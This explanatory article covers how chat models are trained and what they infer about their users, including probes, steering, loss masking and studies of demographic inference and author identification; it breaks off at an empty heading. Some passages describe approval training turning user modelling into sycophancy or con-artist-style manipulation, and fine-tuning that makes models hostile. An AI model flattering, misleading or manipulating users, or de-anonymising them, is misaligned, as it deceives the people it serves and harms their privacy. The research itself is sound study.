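# What chat models learn about their users from conversation data

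## How a chat model is built, and the question about its users

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, run on such models. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This procedure doesn't refer to a user, but users write much of the text that a chat model continues, and they reveal a lot about themselves in it, including their age, their occupation, their opinions and the answer they hope for. Researchers have therefore asked how much of this information a chat model detects and how it affects the answers.

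### One stream of text, two speakers

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, although the person typing sees separate messages. Software produces that sequence with a chat template, a set of rules for placing special tokens around each message to mark who wrote it. A message from the person is a user turn, and a reply from the model is an assistant turn.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models, gives an example. A hidden instruction tells the model to talk like a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant answers six, and the user asks whether it is sure. The model receives all of this as one sequence, in which a marker opens each turn and identifies its role, and another marker closes it. The pirate instruction comes first, in a system turn (the role for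 instructions from whoever runs the service). The user's question, the assistant's answer and the user's follow-up come next, each in its own turn. The sequence ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn. The network continues from there until it produces a closing marker, and the software displays the resulting text as the reply.

Templates differ between model developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, use a format with different markers and an extra role for software developers. OpenAI warns that the models do not work correctly without this format.

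The same weights, meaning the numbers the network learned in training, produce the probabilities for every token in the sequence, whoever wrote it. Only the last marker makes the model write as the assistant. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) added the marker that opens a user turn after an assistant's reply, and the model then wrote the user's next message. They had to modify the templates to do this, because chat software doesn't normally need the model to write user turns. The model also has little practice at writing them. When Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, had Claude continue the human side of a transcript, they described the task as "very out-of-distribution" for the later part of Claude's training, meaning far from anything it covered.

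### Three stages of training

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a network with initially random weights on books, news articles, code, forum threads and other text. At each position in the text, the training procedure computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

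The result is a base model, which continues nearly any kind of text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. A base model can still act as a rough assistant if it is given a suitable document to complete. Marks and colleagues describe an early experiment in which the developers placed fourteen sample conversations, each featuring a helpful assistant, before the user's question.

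Supervised fine-tuning makes the habit reliable. Developers collect example conversations, lay them out in the chat template and train on them with the same loss as before. They usually compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens. This practice, known as loss masking, greatly affects what this stage can teach the model about users. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. The later Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

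In the remaining stage, developers train the chat model on judgments of replies. People, or sometimes another AI model, compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices the developers train a reward model, a network that gives any reply a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a judge preferring reply A to reply B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is two points higher. The chat model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers also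 train on the thumbs-up that users give. In each case the score reflects what somebody preferred, whatever their reason, and Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective".

Some reinforcement learning on chat models uses verifiable rewards rather than preferences. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often determine whether an answer is right, and developers now put much of their computing power into this kind of training. Training in 2026 also takes more than three steps. Several developers train separate specialist models and then distil their skills into one; Kimi K3, a Chinese model, used nine specialists. Pretraining, fine-tuning on conversations and training on rewards remain the main steps.

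### Activations, probes and steering

As the network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The weights stay the same across conversations, while the activations depend on the text so far. If a user has mentioned the Eiffel Tower, the activations differ from those produced if the user has mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo. Information the network has extracted from earlier text can influence the reply only through the activations, so researchers look for it there. They have also studied commercial models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

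A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, near (3, 1) when the user lived in France and near (1, 3) when the user lived in Japan. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first would return about 2 for users in France and about −2 for users in Japan, so the sign would tell them apart. A real probe uses thousands of numbers and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The score may even reflect little beyond the user's wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that counts of words and letter sequences predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status almost as well as published probes of Llama-2-Chat-13B.

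Steering tests whether the network uses the information a probe detects. The researcher subtracts one group's average activations from another's and adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes. In the invented layer, the difference between Japan and France is (−2, 2), and adding it turns France's (3, 1) into Japan's (1, 3). If the model then switches from quoting prices in euros to quoting them in yen, those numbers affect its reply. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) traces the technique to work from 2019.

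Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, applied a version of this technique to models' representations of their users, using vectors that point, for instance, from male to female. In one illustration, shifting the user's apparent income from middle to low makes the model suggest cheaper travel options. Because any change to the activations may disrupt a network, they also tested random vectors of the same size. On Llama-3.1-8B, their vectors flipped 78% of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user, while the random vectors flipped 13%.

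### What a latent user model is

In a talk, Viegas (2024) described a chatbot whose behaviour seemed to have "flipped" once a dress came up in the conversation, and asked whether the system held an internal model of the user's gender. A latent user model is information about the user, in a chat model's activations, that affects its replies. "Model" here means a representation of the person, not the language model that contains it. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group Transluce, requires both that the activations correlate with some attribute of the user and that changing them changes what the model writes. In its example, a user who has not claimed to be French mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, and when asked for "the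 capital", it says Paris.

Many products also keep a stored profile of the user, which is easy to confuse with a latent user model. ChatGPT keeps a list of saved memories, such as a name or a dietary preference, and can also draw on past chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also curated memories in the background, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that users cannot see everything it gathers. A stored profile is data that a company keeps between conversations, and users can delete at least some of it, whereas a latent user model forms afresh as the network processes each conversation, including a person's first. A stored profile can influence the latent model, because the network processes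 whatever the software retrieves from memory along with the rest of its input.

A latent user model is also different from what the model says when asked about the user. Training shapes that answer like any other assistant turn, so the model may hedge or decline to guess. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, a second network that answers questions about the chat model's activations, and it often did better than asking the chat model directly. The latent user model and the stated answer are still connected. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, steering a model's activations towards the user's true age group made its stated guesses more accurate, and steering them away made the guesses worse. Researchers also differ in what they count as a model's belief about the user. Holmov and colleagues use the model's multiple-choice answers about the user. Choi and colleagues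 prefer to ask an indirect question, such as where to renew a driving licence, and see which country the reply assumes, which they call a revealed belief. In both cases, "belief" is shorthand for a pattern in the model's output and does not settle whether the model has a mind.

A model's picture of its user can differ from the facts. The person who mentioned the Eiffel Tower may be a tourist from Ohio. If the model keeps quoting prices in euros, its latent user model is of a French person, and that mistaken picture explains the reply. This is why Holmov and colleagues say that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth. A good deal of research does measure models against the facts. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post from the MATS research training programme, gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of a set of dating profiles and asked about the author. The model got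 the gender right 86% of the time, against about 50% for a baseline that used only the make-up of the population. It got sexual orientation right 67% of the time, well below the baseline's 93%. These figures compare the model's answers with the truth, and don't measure whether it would have treated these people differently in conversation.

### The argument in five premises

*Language Models Model Us* also contains an early version of much of the argument connecting training to flattery and deception. The full argument has five premises.

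1. **Training rewards predicting user turns.** The loss falls when a network gives a high probability to what a person writes next. How far this applies to messages addressed to an assistant depends on what the pretraining text contains and on which tokens the developers mask later.
2. **Good prediction requires inferring traits, beliefs and goals.** Marks and colleagues hold that to continue a forum thread a network has to simulate the people in it, down to their aims and personalities. The rival possibility is that regularities of wording do most of the work.
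3. **These inferences survive in the finished assistant.** In favour of this, Marks and colleagues cite evidence that chat models reuse representations from pretraining. On the other side, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) points out that developers optimize chat models for exhaustive, tidy replies, and users rarely write like that.
4. **The assistant's replies depend on them.** A probe that finds the user's age in the activations is not enough here. Changing what the model has inferred must change what it tells the user.
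5. **Training for approval turns that dependence into sycophancy or manipulation.** Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear. Choi and colleagues argue that an accurate picture of the user helps a model to earn high ratings honestly, and helps it just as much to exploit gaps in a rater's judgment. *Language Models Model Us* compares the worst case to a con artist, who has to know the victim well to remain believable.

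Some of the premises can be true without the others. Choi and colleagues think that RLHF by itself leads models to represent their users, because knowing what a rater likes helps a model get more reward. If so, a latent user model could arise and lead to flattery even if no stage of training had rewarded correct guesses at a user's next message. A model could also predict people very well, retain everything it had inferred about them and adapt its replies accordingly, yet not flatter them, if its raters had consistently marked flattery down.

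## Which parts of training reward predicting the user

Pretraining rewards a network for predicting whatever people write, and it is by far the largest stage of training. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a paper on a tool that finds a model's phrases in its training text, gives token counts for OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used 4,575 billion tokens. Midtraining, which continues pretraining on more carefully selected text, used 34 billion. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together used 1.6 billion, about one token in 3,000. The first premise of the argument therefore depends mostly on pretraining, and on whether the later stages preserve what a network learned there.

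### Both sides of the thread

Suppose someone on a forum asks why her sourdough won't rise, a stranger suggests a warmer kitchen, and she answers that her kitchen is already at 26 degrees. The pretraining loss covers all three posts, so a network lowers its loss by predicting her objection just as much as by predicting the stranger's advice. The same is true of interviews and published chat logs.

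Developers adjust the mix of this text before training the network on it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on the next model in the series, trained a classifier to score web pages for quality. Its examples of good text included ELI5, a set of Reddit questions with plain-language answers, and WildChat, a set of conversations between people and GPT-based chatbots. *Olmo 3* then repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times and discarded many of the worst. This probably increases the share of web text that reads like questions and answers.

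Of the 100 billion tokens in the midtraining data, 5.9 billion are multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote from Reddit posts and comments. The rewriting keeps the facts but mostly removes the voice of the person asking.

The same mix holds 1.1 billion tokens of chat examples, with blank lines between messages instead of special tokens. Midtraining normally keeps the loss on every token, and if it did here, the model was also trained to predict the user's messages. The developers had tried including the special tokens, but the model then wrote them into its answers. This broke the automatic scoring, and its result on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0. PLaMo 2, a Japanese model, was pretrained with a special separator token, on question-and-answer data among other text. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) credits this with giving the model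 some chat ability before fine-tuning.

### What masking removes and what it leaves

Loss masking takes the user's tokens out of the loss during supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, an early comparison of open fine-tuning datasets, wrote the masked loss in a form equivalent to this:

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, and p is the probability the network assigned to it given all the tokens before it. The mask mⱼ is 1 if the token is in an assistant turn and 0 if it is in a user turn.

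Take an invented conversation of six tokens, leaving out the markers. The user writes "Vegan dinner?" and the assistant answers "Try lentil soup".

| Token | Written by | Probability | Loss without masking | Loss with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | user | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| dinner | user | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| ? | user | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Try | assistant | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| lentil | assistant | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
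| soup | assistant | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Total | | | 11.29 | 3.69 |

Two thirds of the unmasked loss comes from the user's three tokens, since it is hard to guess how a stranger will open a conversation. If the network learned to give "Vegan" a probability of 0.02, the unmasked total would fall to 10.60 but the masked total would stay at 3.69, because masking removes any reward for predicting the user's words.

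Suppose the network raises the probability of "lentil" from 0.2 to 0.6. Both totals fall by 1.10. The obvious way to do this without recommending lentils to everybody is to use the word "Vegan". The network computes activations for the user's tokens, masked or not, and uses them to predict the reply, so training still adjusts how it processes the user's message. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue models that receive written biographies of the speakers, states that under its own masked loss the biographies and earlier turns remain available as context but are not prediction targets.

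An unmasked loss therefore rewards detecting anything that shapes how the user writes, such as age, schooling or mood, whereas a masked loss rewards detecting a trait only if the example replies vary with it. If the examples recommend the same soup to teenagers and pensioners, masked fine-tuning does not reward the network for telling them apart.

The usual reasons for masking have little to do with users. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that computing loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can make a model memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on post-training, sets the mask to 0 for user turns because they are "context, not the model's output". It also warns that a model trained on tool results and web pages learns to make them up.

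Recent practice follows this advice. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of Mellum 2, a model from the software company JetBrains, and neither has a loss on user turns. The version that answers directly has a loss on every assistant turn. The version that reasons first has a loss only on the last assistant turn and its reasoning, so the developers cut each long conversation into as many as five examples, each ending at a different reply. Researchers who want a model that writes like a user put the loss on user turns instead, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) did with WildChat.

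Reinforcement learning usually doesn't reward the model for predicting user turns either. A user's message in the middle of a conversation serves only as context for the next reply.

### Giving the prompt some weight

A few researchers have asked whether a mask of exactly 0 is the best choice. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) replaced the mask with separate adjustable weights for prompt and response tokens. With a prompt weight of 0.2 and a response weight of 1, the conversation about lentils would have a total loss of 0.2 × 7.60 + 3.69 = 5.21, before averaging over the tokens.

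They tried every combination of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the prompt and the response, except two zeros, which makes 35 settings. They ran each on five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, 525 training runs in all, and scored the results on five benchmarks. The conventional setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by 0.45% to 20.25%, with an average of 6.55%.

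That average somewhat overstates the method's benefit. It compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, chosen on the same benchmarks that measure the gain, so luck alone would produce some improvement. Not all the gains come from predicting prompts, either. Chatterjee and colleagues also looked at each benchmark separately, which gives 75 cases. The best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of them and zero in the other 32, which means ignoring the prompt worked best in those cases.

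One result suggests that predicting prompts teaches something useful. Models fine-tuned on the largest dataset to predict only the prompts, not the responses, improved on four of the five benchmarks.

In a simpler comparison, *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 school mathematics problems in nine languages, once with the prompts masked and once without. Across the five African languages tested, the unmasked model averaged 31.8% and the masked one 29.7%. The masked model did better in Igbo, Hausa, English and French. With 250 questions per language, many of these gaps are only a few answers. Ogundepo and colleagues suggest that the extra loss on the prompts helps the model learn the African languages, which were rare in its pretraining data.

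Neither study measured what a model knows about its users. The benchmarks cover exam knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and general answer quality. The largest gain that Chatterjee and colleagues report came from Alpaca-Cleaned, a dataset with no users to learn about because an older OpenAI model wrote its prompts. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model with and without a loss on real people's messages, then compare how well each version infers who is writing.

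Their analysis of probabilities bears more directly on the first premise. On examples from the largest dataset, they compared three base models with conventionally fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning hardly changed the probability of the responses, except in Mistral-7B, but it lowered the probability of the prompts. The models thus became worse at predicting prompts, which the masked loss does not penalize. Many of these prompts are tasks from academic datasets, so part of the drop may reflect their format more than anything about people.

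An experiment comparing simulated users with real ones is consistent with this. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) had a base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, and its post-trained counterpart each play the user in a writing task. The base model behaved more like real users on all three measures. The experiment covered one pair of models and one task.

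### Putting the user's reply back into training

Three methods from 2026 do train the assistant on what happens after it answers. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest. Its assistant writes a draft, predicts how the user would respond, and revises the draft if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied. The user sees only the final draft. The training loss has two parts. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning on whether the task succeeded, with a small penalty for the user's effort, and it still masks user messages. The second is the negative log-likelihood of the user's reply to each draft, the same kind of loss as in pretraining. It is scaled so that its effect on the weights is at most half that of the first.

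The assistant is Qwen3-8B, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays the user with access to reference information about the task. Because the user is simulated, it can reply to drafts that the assistant discarded, which a real user would never have seen.

The trained assistant solved 79.6% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for the same model trained by reinforcement learning with a simple prompt. Some of that gain comes from the drafting routine, since a version with the same routine but no prediction loss solved 77.8%. The prediction loss raised scores in all six comparisons across mathematics, coding and writing, although several differences are small relative to their standard errors. It also cut the number of user replies needed by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

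Zeng and colleagues also scored how much the wording of the predictions overlapped with the users' actual replies, on a scale of 0 to 100. The version trained with the prediction loss scored 19.7 in mathematics, 43.8 in coding and 35.8 in writing. The version trained without it scored 14.0, 12.8 and 15.8, even though it also wrote predictions and received the same reward for finishing the task. In this setting, rewarding task success alone did little to teach the model to predict the user's next reply.

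It is not known how much of this would carry over to people, and Zeng and colleagues say the most important next step is a study with human users. A simulator may have stock phrases that are easier to learn than a person's reactions. Their routine relies on such phrases, since it uses fixed rules built from tens of thousands of the simulator's replies to classify a predicted reply as satisfied or not.

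*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict what will happen after each of its actions, and rewards predictions that are close in meaning to the actual outcome. A separate network turns the prediction and the outcome into lists of numbers, and the model earns a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. One of the two test environments, τ²-Bench, simulates customer service. There, the model predicts either the output of a software tool or a message from a simulated customer, played by a large Qwen3 model.

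This training raised the share of customer-service tasks Qwen3-8B solved from 31.9% to 38.8%. Adding reinforcement learning on task success afterwards raised it to 43.7%, compared with 38.0% for reinforcement learning alone. Training on the same data to reproduce the exact wording of the next event lowered the model's score from its starting point to 27.9%. This seems to conflict with the success of Zeng and colleagues with a loss on exact wording, but they combined theirs with a task reward and limited its influence. The customer-service scores also reflect training to predict both tool outputs and customers' messages, so they don't show how much predicting the customer contributed. The method brought larger gains in the other environment, a text game about household chores that has no user.

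Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, worked with real people's messages and never asked the model to write one. Their example is a user who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that they said yes or no only. The method runs the model twice over its original reply, once as usual and once with the complaint added to the prompt. Each token of the reply then gets a score:

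A = log [ p(token | conversation, follow-up) / p(token | conversation) ]

Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.06 once the complaint was added to its context. The comma's score would be log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, and training would make the comma less likely. If the user changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and training would change little.

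The model has to give the better reply before the user complains, so it can improve only by inferring what the user wants from the conversation so far. In that sense the method rewards anticipating users, even though the loss never includes their tokens. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, the method amounts to maximizing the satisfaction of whichever user is typing. They warn that users' follow-ups can reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method by itself has no way to separate these harmful signals from benign ones.

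Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected because the users' messages contained feedback, which yielded about 50,000 follow-ups. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark scores, for instance from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, it reached 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its mathematics and coding scores fell slightly. The gains are modest, but they come from people reacting to real answers. The researchers returned to simulated users for their experiments on adapting to one individual.

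### Who wrote the user turns

Even if fine-tuning trained a model to predict every user turn, the model would learn about people only if people had written those turns, and often they haven't. In 2023, Wang and colleagues listed twelve fine-tuning datasets with about a million examples in total. Models generated 48% of the examples, including the prompts. Another 30% came from academic datasets with added instructions, and 17% came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. People wrote the remaining 5% from scratch for fine-tuning.

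The fine-tuning set for the chat version of *Olmo 3* has a similar balance. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), which reused the set, reports that it has about 2.15 million examples. WildChat accounts for 302,406 of them, or 14%. The developers replaced older models' replies with new ones from GPT-4.1, and they removed or reduced some kinds of message, such as bare greetings and requests for pictures. In early tests, adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2, far more than any other source did. The new replies may have contributed as much to this gain as the users' messages.

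Much of the rest is synthetic. About 255,000 prompts come from a technique in which a model receives a short description of a person and writes a problem to suit that person. Ogundepo and colleagues used the same technique. In one example, GPT-4o received a description of a middle-aged chef in Kumasi, Ghana, and wrote an arithmetic problem in Nigerian Pidgin about the price of tomatoes, yam and fish. A model that learned to predict this prompt would learn GPT-4o's idea of a Ghanaian chef. Another 200,000 examples in the Olmo 3 set are conversations about using software tools, in which OpenAI models wrote the user's requests, the tools' outputs and the assistant's replies.

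Follow-up messages, in which users react to an answer, are even scarcer. *TurnWise* (2026) describes the Olmo 3 set as mainly single-turn and proposes a way to generate longer conversations. GPT-4.1 writes either paraphrases of a real WildChat prompt, to imitate a dissatisfied user, or related questions, to imitate a curious one. The software then places these before the real prompt as earlier turns. Because GPT-4.1 writes each turn independently, none of them responds to what the assistant has just said.

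When real people wrote the messages, each collection came from particular people in a particular setting. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven collections a conversation came from. Even with the assistant's replies hidden and telltale tags removed, the classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Matching pairs of collections by topic, type of request and length lowered accuracy by only three to six percentage points.

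HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built from conversations with paid crowdworkers, was the easiest collection to recognize. WildChat's users volunteered to use free GPT-based chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, and Suh and Chang cite evidence that they were more engaged than users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users were also writing to a machine, and people expect different things from a chatbot than from a stranger on a forum.

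## Why predicting a person's next message favours a model of that person

The second premise is that a network cannot predict people's messages very well without inferring something about the writers, such as what they know or want. Basic probability shows why this inference helps and how little it helps with each prediction.

### A belief about the writer

Suppose the people on a help forum come in several types, and nothing marks which type wrote a given message. The probability of the next message m, given everything written so far (h), is then

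P(m | h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · P(m | z, h)

Here z is a type of writer, P(z | h) is the current belief that this writer is of that type, and P(m | z, h) is the probability that a writer of that type would write m at this point. Once m arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each type by the probability of m under that type, then rescales the beliefs to sum to 1.

Suppose users are either novices or experts, in equal numbers. One user's first message is four times as likely to come from a novice as from an expert, which raises the probability that she is a novice from 0.5 to 0.8. She then gets a technical answer. A novice would reply "What does that mean?" with probability 0.30, and an expert with probability 0.02. A predictor that ignores her first message gives this reply a probability of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16. A predictor that uses her first message gives it 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 ×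 0.02 = 0.244. The table shows both predictors' losses in bits, where a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 (0.69 in nats).

| | Ignores her first message | Uses her first message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that she is a novice | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of "What does that mean?" | 0.160 | 0.244 |
| Loss if she writes it | 2.644 | 2.035 |
| Loss if she writes something else | 0.252 | 0.404 |
| Average loss | 0.835 | 0.802 |

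Using the first message lowers the prediction loss by 0.61 bits when she asks the question, but she asks it only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise it raises the loss by 0.15 bits. The average saving is about 0.03 bits. It takes nearly 400 such exchanges before that average is two standard errors above zero, so a network trained on a few hundred conversations might never learn to use the clue. A network is more likely to learn it in pretraining, which covers trillions of tokens, and because what the first message suggests about her also helps to predict her vocabulary and later questions.

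The formula does not prove that a network holds any belief about her. A rule that links certain words in a first message to "What does that mean?" would produce the same 0.244. The argument for a belief is that it takes less storage than a list of rules. If every message can be one of ten kinds, five messages can form 100,000 different histories, and the list needs an entry for each. With two types of user, the belief is a single number. "What does that mean?" is 15 times likelier from a novice, so it raises the odds that she is one from 4:1 to 60:1, and the predictor then no longer needs a record of how she phrased her messages. Real conversations are less simple, because what people write also depends on what they have already said.

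### Personas learned in pretraining

Marks and colleagues make a similar argument about real text. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They argue that a network needs some grasp of the characters to continue a story, just as it needs some procedure for multiplying to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this takes a model of what Linda and David each want and believe, and a model of the story's implied author.

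They also discuss the idea that a base model implicitly keeps a distribution over the sort of author who might have written its input, which is the P(z | h) of the formula. Fine-tuning would then shift that distribution. This would explain why models fine-tuned to slip security holes into code, unasked, also become hostile in unrelated conversations. Someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious author more probable. If the prompts in the training examples openly ask for insecure code, the general hostility does not appear. Marks and colleagues think that treating all fine-tuning this way goes somewhat too far.

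Some of the evidence from Marks and colleagues comes from inside the networks. Certain internal features respond to human characters who are sarcastic or secretive, and adding the same features to a model's activations makes the Assistant behave that way. The network therefore seems to represent the people in its text and the character it plays similarly. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the character, though, and gives little indication of how a chat model represents its user. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. They add that representations left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

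### A hidden variable with a known answer

Nobody can list all the hidden causes behind a real person's writing, or calculate what an ideal reader should believe about them. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known hidden cause to generated text. Gemma-2-2B, a small base model from Google, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions in its activations. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before the steering switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter network on these documents alone, with no labels for the active direction.

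Because the rules were known, Jerpelea could compute an ideal observer's belief at each token, much as in the novice example but with eight types. A linear probe of the new network's activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer. The probe also explained about half the variation in the observer's probabilities (R² = 0.49). Each token carried only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence, so a network can learn to detect and accumulate a faint signal through ordinary next-token training.

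Jerpelea also trained a control network on text that used the same eight directions, but in which the active one could jump to any of the others. It still reached 52% accuracy and an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents, so most of the tracking came from recognizing how each direction affects the wording, and knowledge of the ring added a little. The planted variable is also far simpler than a person, and Jerpelea tried only one small network per condition.

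### What models infer from real people's writing

The 2024 experiment with dating profiles, described earlier, was an early test on real authors. GPT-3.5 correctly identified whether an author had a college education 79% of the time, against a baseline of 56%, and ethnicity 82% of the time, against 60%. It was right about whether the author was over 30 66% of the time, against 53%, but the probabilities it gave for age were no better than the baseline's. Removing profiles that contained words indicating the author's gender lowered its accuracy on gender only slightly, from 90% to 88%.

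Newer models can sometimes identify who wrote a text. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported in April that Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished snippets of 150 words every time she tried it. In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues ran the test on a large scale in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). They gave a model one text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference, though neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same subreddit over the previous year.

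Recognition on this scale depends on having seen the person's writing in training. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0.

Another of their experiments connects recognizing a writer with predicting one. They gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, had it write two comments in the style of each, and then asked it who had written them. Of the 166 accounts that the model rated as familiar and had also identified from real comments, it named 45% from at least one imitation. It named only 4% of the 219 accounts that it rated as familiar but could not identify from real comments. The same information about someone's writing apparently helps the model both recognize it and produce more of it. However, the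 same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not convince a human reader.

Most people who use a chatbot are strangers to it in this sense, and the model can at best infer what kind of person they are. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, using ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who also stated their age, gender and country. The researchers removed the assistant's replies and every message that a filter flagged as openly stating a demographic trait. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, then predicted the traits from the remaining messages. The table gives its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lower when the model misses members of a group or wrongly adds people to it.

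| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B | Simple classifier using text features | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The model needed only the first 5% of a person's messages for most of the people whose country or gender it eventually got right. Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated questions about Linux or finance as signs that the person was a man, and it classified about half of the women as men. It often placed fluent English speakers from Pakistan and Nigeria in the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

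Shorter texts can reveal much less. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed the traits of 1,000 social media users from their posts. Its accuracy on race was 79%, the same as if it had answered "White" every time. It correctly identified 96% of the White users and 17% of the Black users. On gender it did modestly better than always giving the most common answer, but on most of the traits tested it did no better than that.

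### Surface cues or a model of the person

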